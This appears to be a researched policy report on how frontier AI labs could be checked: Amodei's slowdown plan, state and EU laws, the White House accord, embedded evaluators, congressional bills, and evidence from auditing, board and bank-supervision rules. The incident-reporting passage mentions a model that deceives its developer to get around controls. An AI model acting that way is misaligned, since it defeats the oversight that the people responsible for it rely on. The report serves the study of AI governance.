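The September plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, starts with outside evaluators because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without a way to verify it. Anthropic took this step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require such evaluators at other frontier companies.

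The other steps depend on coordination between companies and governments, and he thought some of it would be legally difficult without government support. In the United States, competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. A statute avoids that problem because the companies don't have to agree with each other.

On November 30, Amodei went further and outlined five principles for legislation. Parekh summarizes them roughly as follows:

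- Labs would assess the risks of every frontier model once they start training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs, as bank examiners do inside banks.
- Labs would wait for a set period before using a new model to help build its successors.
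- An agency would hold back models that reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards.

Parekh thinks the power to block training and the capability thresholds together come close to a license to train. In September Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that labs use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds, because they reward a lab for making its models safer.

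Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, though its CEO, Amodei, suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He said the company might lengthen its wait over time.

Suppose a lab finishes a model every 150 days, and each new model makes its research 20 percent faster than the last. The lab can keep using the old model while it waits to use the new one, so a 14-day wait adds only about two days to the cycle. Waits of 60 and 90 days would add 10 and 15 days. On these assumptions, Anthropic accepted a short delay on its own and put off the longer one until a time when its rivals might share it.

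Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that it helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. If his account is right, a leading lab can accept a substantial delay without a law requiring it, at least once and while it has plenty of money.

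### Who agreed and who objected

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to the September essay. Hours after the November essay came out, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Labs would raise these limits only after proving their safeguards. But Parekh points out that Altman and Brockman proposed no waiting period, role for government or means of enforcement.

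Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. That is a reason to suspect Amodei's motives, though the leading lab also has the most to lose from a pause that its rivals ignore.

Many advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, also signed a letter asking the Senate for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. Schiff (2026) called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them at all companies. President Trump opposed the slowdown.

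### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires labs to publish and report information. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

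SB 53 lets a lab decide for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and the reason for the change within 30 days. So the state could fine a lab that secretly broke a promise to pause, but not one that openly withdrew the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

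New York's RAISE Act was stricter than California's law when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives labs 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

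California can fine a lab up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. IAPP's *A view from DC* contrasts these limits with an early draft of a federal bill, which would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The state fines can therefore embarrass a leading lab but will hardly change what is profitable for it.

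### The European code of practice

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk across the EU. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent would be about $2 billion.

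The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They also agree to use independent external evaluators in most cases and to assign responsibility for overseeing risk to a body such as a board committee or an independent council. The company still decides whether to release the model.

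OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but it has to show that it does in another way. The two founder-controlled labs were the most reluctant of the five, though their objections were mainly about copyright and legal uncertainty, not Musk's or Zuckerberg's power.

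### The conditions on OpenAI

The strongest American requirements for a check inside a company apply to OpenAI alone. California's and Delaware's attorneys general set them in October 2025 before allowing the company to restructure. Besides preserving the Foundation's control of the board and its safety committee's veto, they settled several points that an ordinary company could decide for itself:

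- When the commercial company's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The chair of the safety committee can't sit on the commercial board, but can attend its meetings and see its papers.
- Within a year, the Foundation needed at least two directors who weren't also on the commercial board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

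The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, about a month before its deadline to appoint a second separate director. The attorneys general therefore probably influenced who oversees OpenAI, although the Foundation might have wanted him anyway.

These conditions are harder to remove than a voluntary trust, because OpenAI's leaders need to satisfy public officials as well as their own investors. But the officials could not have demanded the same of Meta or xAI, which were never charities. OpenAI is therefore legally required to keep a check that its rivals don't have to keep, and a mandate covering every lab is meant to prevent that difference.

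### Federal approval without a new law

The federal government already decides when some models reach the public, though no statute sets up an approval process. OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got permission for a broad launch in July 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. The month before, officials had used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's newest models.

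| Instrument | Whom it covers | Can an outside body stop a model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers, from 2027 | No |
| AI Act (European Union) | Developers that offer powerful models in the EU | Yes, the European Commission |
| Attorneys general's conditions | OpenAI | Yes, the Foundation's safety committee |
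| Export controls and informal federal review | Labs the government chooses | Yes, federal officials |

Officials can apply an informal veto to a founder-controlled lab as easily as to one with a trust. But companies can't plan for such a veto, and officials can use it to punish a lab they dislike. A law would at least give officials criteria to follow and give labs grounds for appeal.

### The White House accord

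Six companies promised in September 2026 to adopt several checks at once. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Zuckerberg and Musk signed for their companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against hacking and weapons risks.
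2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal teams and the auditors, receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no new legal duty and leaves open whether Congress should later turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, credited Trump's leadership for getting the companies to accept responsibility.

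The board committee would not give founder-controlled labs the kind of check they lack. An independent director is usually someone who doesn't work for the company or do significant business with it, and Zuckerberg and Musk could appoint such people and later vote them out. The committee could still help, because directors who receive an auditor's written warning will find it harder to say that they didn't know. The warning would give them information and some legal exposure, but they still couldn't veto a decision.

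On December 3, the companies promised a White House task force that they would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to 凤凰网, which cites Semafor. The board committees and the standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The "critical areas" that the controls must monitor are still undefined. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX, xAI's parent, among the companies that set these dates.

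The accord provides no penalty if Meta and SpaceX miss them. Meeting them would show that founder-controlled labs can accept outside audits without a law requiring it, but would not yet show that these labs will let anyone overrule their founders.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both labs have begun letting outsiders watch their work from inside. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's plan in September. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) said the company had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

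OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

These evaluators are entitled to information and can share it with others, but they cannot block anything. They could still make other checks more effective. If they report to OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees as well as to the public, those bodies could get an independent account of what is happening inside their labs.

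According to The Straits Times, METR has published a finding that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That could alarm regulators but also please investors, so its publication doesn't show whether Anthropic would let a purely damaging report appear in full. The arrangement also covers only two labs. Unless a law requires it to let evaluators in, a founder-controlled rival can keep them out and avoid both the effort and the bad publicity.

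### Three bills in Congress

Three bills before Congress would create wider duties. Each would set up an evaluation system and a regulator in the Commerce Department, and would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
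| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Government safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Models used only internally | Emergency orders covered them in the July version | Approval applies to release | Testing before internal use as well |
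| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to Amodei's November proposal. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow and require human oversight of the lab's research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Its sponsors promised civil penalties and emergency powers in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

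The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, sorted developers into tiers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report on new models and on incidents. Companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years also had to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, about five companies, also had to hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment.

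Revenue thresholds could leave out some founder-controlled labs. Safe Superintelligence has raised at least $2 billion but sells nothing, so it would have had to file only the basic reports, even if it trained a very powerful model for its own use. xAI's estimated revenue of $3.2 billion a year was below the top threshold in June, though SpaceX's revenue might also count. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would avoid this gap, but labs and regulators would have to agree on how to measure those capabilities.

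All three bills would make a government agency the main check on labs without changing who controls the companies. Musk would keep his votes at SpaceX, but federal officials could stop his lab from releasing a model. The bills would therefore reduce the difference between founder-controlled labs and those with checks on their leaders, but not eliminate it. xAI would need to satisfy only the government, while OpenAI would also need to satisfy its Foundation's safety committee and would alone bear the burden of any committee requirements stricter than the law.

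A narrower proposal covers only emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model.

### How soon a law could take effect

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. A lab that releases a flagship model every 150 days would release three or four in those 18 months. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as soon as 2027.

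Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Parekh notes that any bill will still need Trump's signature. States may act sooner. On December 7, California legislators introduced bills that would temporarily pause self-improving AI and require stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

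### Whether leading labs would shape the rules to suit themselves

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. Leading labs could benefit from strict rules if compliance has a large fixed cost. A compliance program costing $20 million a year would take 0.03 percent of Anthropic's current annual revenue, but 1 percent of the $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised in 2025. Tiered rules like those in the FRONTIER Act reduce this advantage by exempting smaller companies from the most expensive duties.

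Labs can also lobby for rules that are too weak. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act of July. Under the draft, evaluators could have certified themselves. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would have given no special weight to the department's judgment. The draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm that releasing it might do.

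The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and given the Commerce Department no power to set safety standards later. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic worried more about a government that might target it than about one too weak to enforce rules on everyone. The Pentagon dispute and the export ban make that fear understandable, but a law designed to address it would do little to restrain a reckless rival.

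Anthropic said it would revise the section on state laws. In an essay six weeks after the leak, Amodei supported letting states go further than federal law and letting an agency block training runs. He also asked for a defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions. The change suggests that public criticism can change a lab's position. The bill text Anthropic's lobbyists support in 2027 will be better evidence of its position than the essay.

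### Whether the checks would become paperwork

A mandate could produce reports and committees that change nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework for relying on measurements that don't exist. No agreed test exists for recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop the tests later with the companies it was testing. The framework also leaves key terms such as "severe risk" undefined. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks had a similar problem, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents it covered.

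The July FRONTIER Act was more specific about incidents. It would have required a company to report a model that deceived its developer to get around controls, if the deception happened outside a planned test and showed that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill gave the new regulator 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers.

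Regulators also need enough staff to understand what labs tell them. CAISI's budget is $15 million, about what Anthropic takes in every two hours. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers that too small for systematic testing. An agency with so little money would have to rely on the labs' own tests, so its approval would add delay without much safety.

### Rivals outside the rule

American law can't directly control how a Chinese lab trains its models, so requiring checks at every American lab might remove the disadvantage against xAI but not against DeepSeek. The estimates of America's lead suggest that a short review would use up only a little of it. The United States could also apply its rules to every model sold there, as the European Union does, so that foreign labs with American customers would have the same duties as their American competitors.

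Open-weight models are harder to cover because their developers publish the numerical values that make up the model, so anyone can download, copy and change it. An order to withdraw the model can't delete those copies, so a check has to come before publication. Such a check also can't stop people from using models that foreign developers have already published. But a mandate would still apply to the American labs with the strongest models, where a new danger is most likely to appear first.

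### The case for private certification

Some people want private organizations to check the labs, because governments learn slowly and have trouble hiring experts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* argues that licensed verifiers can update their methods as the technology changes, while the Commerce Department steps in only when a model poses an imminent risk of catastrophe.

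Private certification can be mandatory. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports voluntary certification for everyday risks, such as unreliable business software. For catastrophic risks, it calls for mandatory private verification against a government-set standard. A purely voluntary system would leave the original problem in place, because a lab could avoid the checks by not joining.

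Private verifiers also lack some information that a regulator has. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that only the federal government has classified intelligence, which could matter in judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how AI is regulated, but the point holds for any private tester without a security clearance.

The greater weakness is that labs would choose and pay their verifiers. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, warned that under Anthropic's draft, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Licensing verifiers reduces that danger only if the regulator is willing to revoke licenses. The regulator could also assign a verifier to each lab and collect the fees itself, so that a verifier would not lose its client by reporting that a model was unsafe.

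## What required governance has cost firms in other fields

American public companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to make auditors harder to influence. The act requires that only independent directors sit on a listed company's audit committee, the part of the board that hires the auditor. It also created a regulator to inspect audit firms. Managers must assess the company's financial controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor must also give an opinion on those controls, a step called attestation.

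### What Sarbanes-Oxley costs

Companies with less than $75 million of stock held by the public are exempt from attestation, as are many young companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, followed 98 companies as they lost such an exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, that year. The sample was too small to represent all public companies.

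Staff and software usually cost more than that. In a survey GAO cites, companies with more than $10 billion in revenue spent an average of about $1.8 million a year on internal compliance. By contrast, a small biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

Costs can also grow while the law stays the same. One audit committee member said auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The regulator replied that its standard hadn't changed since 2007.

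It is disputed whether the money buys accurate accounts. In one study GAO reviewed, auditors had warned of weak controls at only 34 percent of the companies that later had to correct their accounts. Cunningham, of the University of Delaware, told a House panel that "compliance is not the same as accuracy", according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. At the same hearing, Allen (2025) presented evidence that attestation may reduce innovation at young companies whatever their size, which would matter for AI labs. But skipping attestation can cost companies money too, since GAO cites several studies in which investors paid less for new stock when companies were allowed to disclose less.

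The rule on independent audit committees had mixed effects. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) compared companies that had to add outside directors with companies that already complied. Performance improved where outsiders could learn about the business easily and worsened where they couldn't.

### Whether the rules drove companies off the stock market

Critics have blamed Sarbanes-Oxley for the falling number of public companies in the United States. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) tested this using companies that keep the value of their publicly held stock just below a regulatory threshold. The more companies do this, the more the rules above the threshold must cost them. The paper estimates that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company a total of 4.1 percent of its market value.

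These costs are large, but they explain only a small part of the decline in listings. The rules did more to discourage companies from listing than to drive listed companies away. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Ewens and colleagues suggest that this is because companies pay some of the cost up front and can't recover it by delisting. The 4.1 percent figure also can't apply to a very large company. At Anthropic's listing price, it would come to about $62 billion, far more than auditors and committees could plausibly cost.

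In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, proposed loosening its rules so that a company would need attestation only after its publicly held stock had been worth at least $2 billion for two years in a row (Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). The full rules would cover only 19.2 percent of companies, but those companies account for 93.5 percent of the value of publicly held stock (Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*). A size threshold can therefore exempt most companies and still cover most of the money invested.

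The proposal would give every newly listed company, however large, at least five years before the full rules applied, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026). If Anthropic listed under these rules, it could probably go without attestation for years, though few companies could afford it more easily.

### Workers on German boards

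Germany offers a closer test of whether a check puts a company at a disadvantage to rivals without one, because a 1994 law kept the check at some companies and exempted others. Until then, nearly all German stock corporations had to let workers elect at least a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives and is involved in large investments. A last-minute political compromise exempted companies that incorporated on or after August 10, 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees. Older companies had to keep their worker directors and couldn't avoid this by reincorporating as new stock corporations.

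*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared companies that incorporated in the two years before the cutoff with companies that incorporated in the two years after. Some economists had predicted that worker directors would discourage investment. Suppose a machine costs $100 and brings in $110. If workers can use their board seats to claim a fifth of that income, the owners would receive only $88, so they don't buy the machine.

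The companies with worker directors didn't invest less than those without. Their fixed assets per worker were roughly 55 to 80 percent higher, though with a very wide margin of error. Wages and profits showed no clear difference. About half of the companies in each group still existed after 20 years. Output per worker was 2 to 8 percent higher, but the data would also fit a drop of nearly 20 percent.

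The remaining dispute is about why the rule had so little effect. *What Does Codetermination Do?*, a research review by Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, points out that worker directors are usually a minority, so shareholders can outvote them if the shareholders stick together. In surveys, most worker representatives say they lack real power over decisions. Large German coal, iron and steel companies must give workers half the board seats, but there is little good evidence on what that does. Workers also want their employer to keep growing, since their jobs depend on it. Trustees who would give up growth for safety might therefore cost a company more than worker directors do.

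### Norway's quota for women on boards

Norway required public limited companies to fill about 40 percent of their board seats with women, at a time when women held 9 percent. The rule became binding in January 2006, and companies that hadn't complied by January 2008 faced forced dissolution, according to the University of Michigan's *Women on board*.

Ahern and Dittmar (2012), in *The Changing of the Boards*, compared companies that had few women directors before the quota with companies that had more. They found that share prices fell when the government announced the plan. Companies that had started with the fewest women directors later lost a large part of their value relative to their assets, about 20 percent for those with all-male boards. Ahern and Dittmar attributed the losses to younger and less experienced directors.

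In *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2016) dispute almost every step of Ahern and Dittmar's analysis. The industry minister surprised investors by backing a quota on Friday, February 22, 2002, but retracted his support the next day. Ahern and Dittmar measured share prices over five days that included both events. Eckbo and colleagues argue that prices fell in response to the retraction, which made a quota less likely.

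They also object to the way Ahern and Dittmar judged whether the fall could be chance. Share prices tend to move together, so 100 companies don't provide 100 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose each company's return typically varies by 5 percentage points. If the returns were independent, the average for 100 companies would have a standard error of 0.5 points, and a 2-point fall would be very unlikely to be chance. If the correlation between any two companies is 0.2, the standard error is

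5 × √((1 + 99 × 0.2) / 100) ≈ 2.3 points,

and a 2-point fall is unremarkable. When Eckbo and colleagues allowed for such correlation, they found no significant reaction to any of the news about the quota.

The 20 percent loss has a different problem: it partly reflects a comparison of large and small companies, because larger companies had more women directors in 2002. The effect appeared only during the financial crisis, which affected large and small companies differently. It was no longer statistically significant when five large state-controlled companies were left out.

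Companies could have avoided Norway's quota for women on boards by becoming private limited companies. Eckbo and colleagues found that listed companies left the exchange only because of mergers, takeovers or bankruptcy, although other researchers thought many had converted to avoid the quota. Changing legal form would have been "relatively simple", Eckbo's team wrote in a blog post, so the companies evidently didn't think the quota was worth escaping. Norway had plenty of qualified women, and the new women directors were better educated and had more professional experience than the women who had served before.

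On balance, the critics have the better case. But the quota changed who sat on boards without changing who chose the directors, so it's a poor guide to the cost of giving outsiders power over a leader.

### Risk committees and examiners at banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required American bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with more than $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2023), Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that didn't, including banks just above and below the $10 billion threshold. They found no evidence that either requirement made banks safer. They acknowledge that the result is weaker for risk officers, because too few banks were close to $50 billion to make the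 same comparison there.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), an earlier version of the study, found that banks did become less risky after the law passed, but the new committees don't seem to have been the reason.

Government supervisors seem to have more effect than required committees. The Federal Reserve divides banks among 12 districts, and its staff spend extra time on the largest in each, so a bank gets more attention if the other banks in its district are small. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) compared the largest banks in each district with similar banks that weren't among the largest in their own districts. The closely watched banks had 15 to 25 percent fewer bad loans, relative to their lending, and steadier earnings. They did not earn less or grow significantly more slowly.

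An earlier version, which Liberty Street Economics (2016) summarized, did find lower returns for shareholders, in proportion to the lower risk. The main doubt is whether the matched banks differed in some way the researchers couldn't see. The study also measures supervisors' total hours, so it can't isolate the effect of examiners who work inside a bank.

In 1983, regulators accidentally removed most of their supervision of savings and loan associations, a type of mortgage lender, in five southern states. The office that oversaw these lenders moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision department refused to go. Two field agents had to cover almost 500 institutions, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*.

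Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and failed more often when they were supervised less. So supervision had probably been slowing their growth. Much of the growth it prevented was reckless, but a reckless firm can still beat its rivals before it fails.

### What made these rules cheap or expensive

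The rules differed in how easily companies could avoid them and in what the required people could learn and do.

| Requirement | How a company could avoid it | What the required people could learn | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor's attestation | Stay private or stay small | Results of their own tests | Publish a bad opinion |
| German worker directors | Almost no way for older stock corporations | Whatever other directors could | Vote, but usually as a minority |
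| Norwegian quota | Change legal form | Whatever other directors could | Vote like other directors |
| Bank risk committee | Stay below the asset threshold | Mostly what managers reported | Question managers and advise the board |
| Bank supervisors | Sometimes switch to another regulator | Internal reports, plus frequent meetings | Order changes, restrict growth, impose fines |

Company size matters most when an expense is fixed, and the leading AI labs are big enough to afford auditors and committees easily. But a 14-day review takes up the same share of a 150-day development cycle at a lab of any size. None of these five requirements routinely made companies wait for permission to launch a product, so their low costs don't show that waiting for approval would be a small burden. Drug approval would be a closer comparison.

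Leading American labs would find a national rule fairly hard to avoid. The AI bills before Congress would apply to private companies as well as listed ones, so a lab couldn't escape them by staying off the stock market. But it could train a model just below a computing threshold, much as some companies keep their stock below a regulatory threshold, and more efficient training would make that easier. Foreign labs may also remain outside the rule. The German evidence suggests that labs bound by the rule could survive such competition, since companies with worker directors survived alongside competitors without them. But worker directors were a weak check, and those companies weren't in a race.

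AI labs do worst on information, because outsiders can't easily understand an unreleased model or the research behind it. Duchin and colleagues found that independent directors hurt performance in this situation. The board committees that six companies promised the White House resemble the bank risk committees that had no measurable effect, though regular reports from outside auditors might make the AI companies' committees better informed. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI can learn more, but they have no power to stop what the companies do.

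Government evaluators would be closer to bank supervisors if they worked inside labs and were backed by an agency that could block a model. This would require far more staff than the federal AI testing office can now afford. Qualified people may also be scarcer than they were in Norway, because many who understand frontier models work for the labs or own shares in them. Under a mandate, every lab and the regulator would be looking for the same few independent experts at once.
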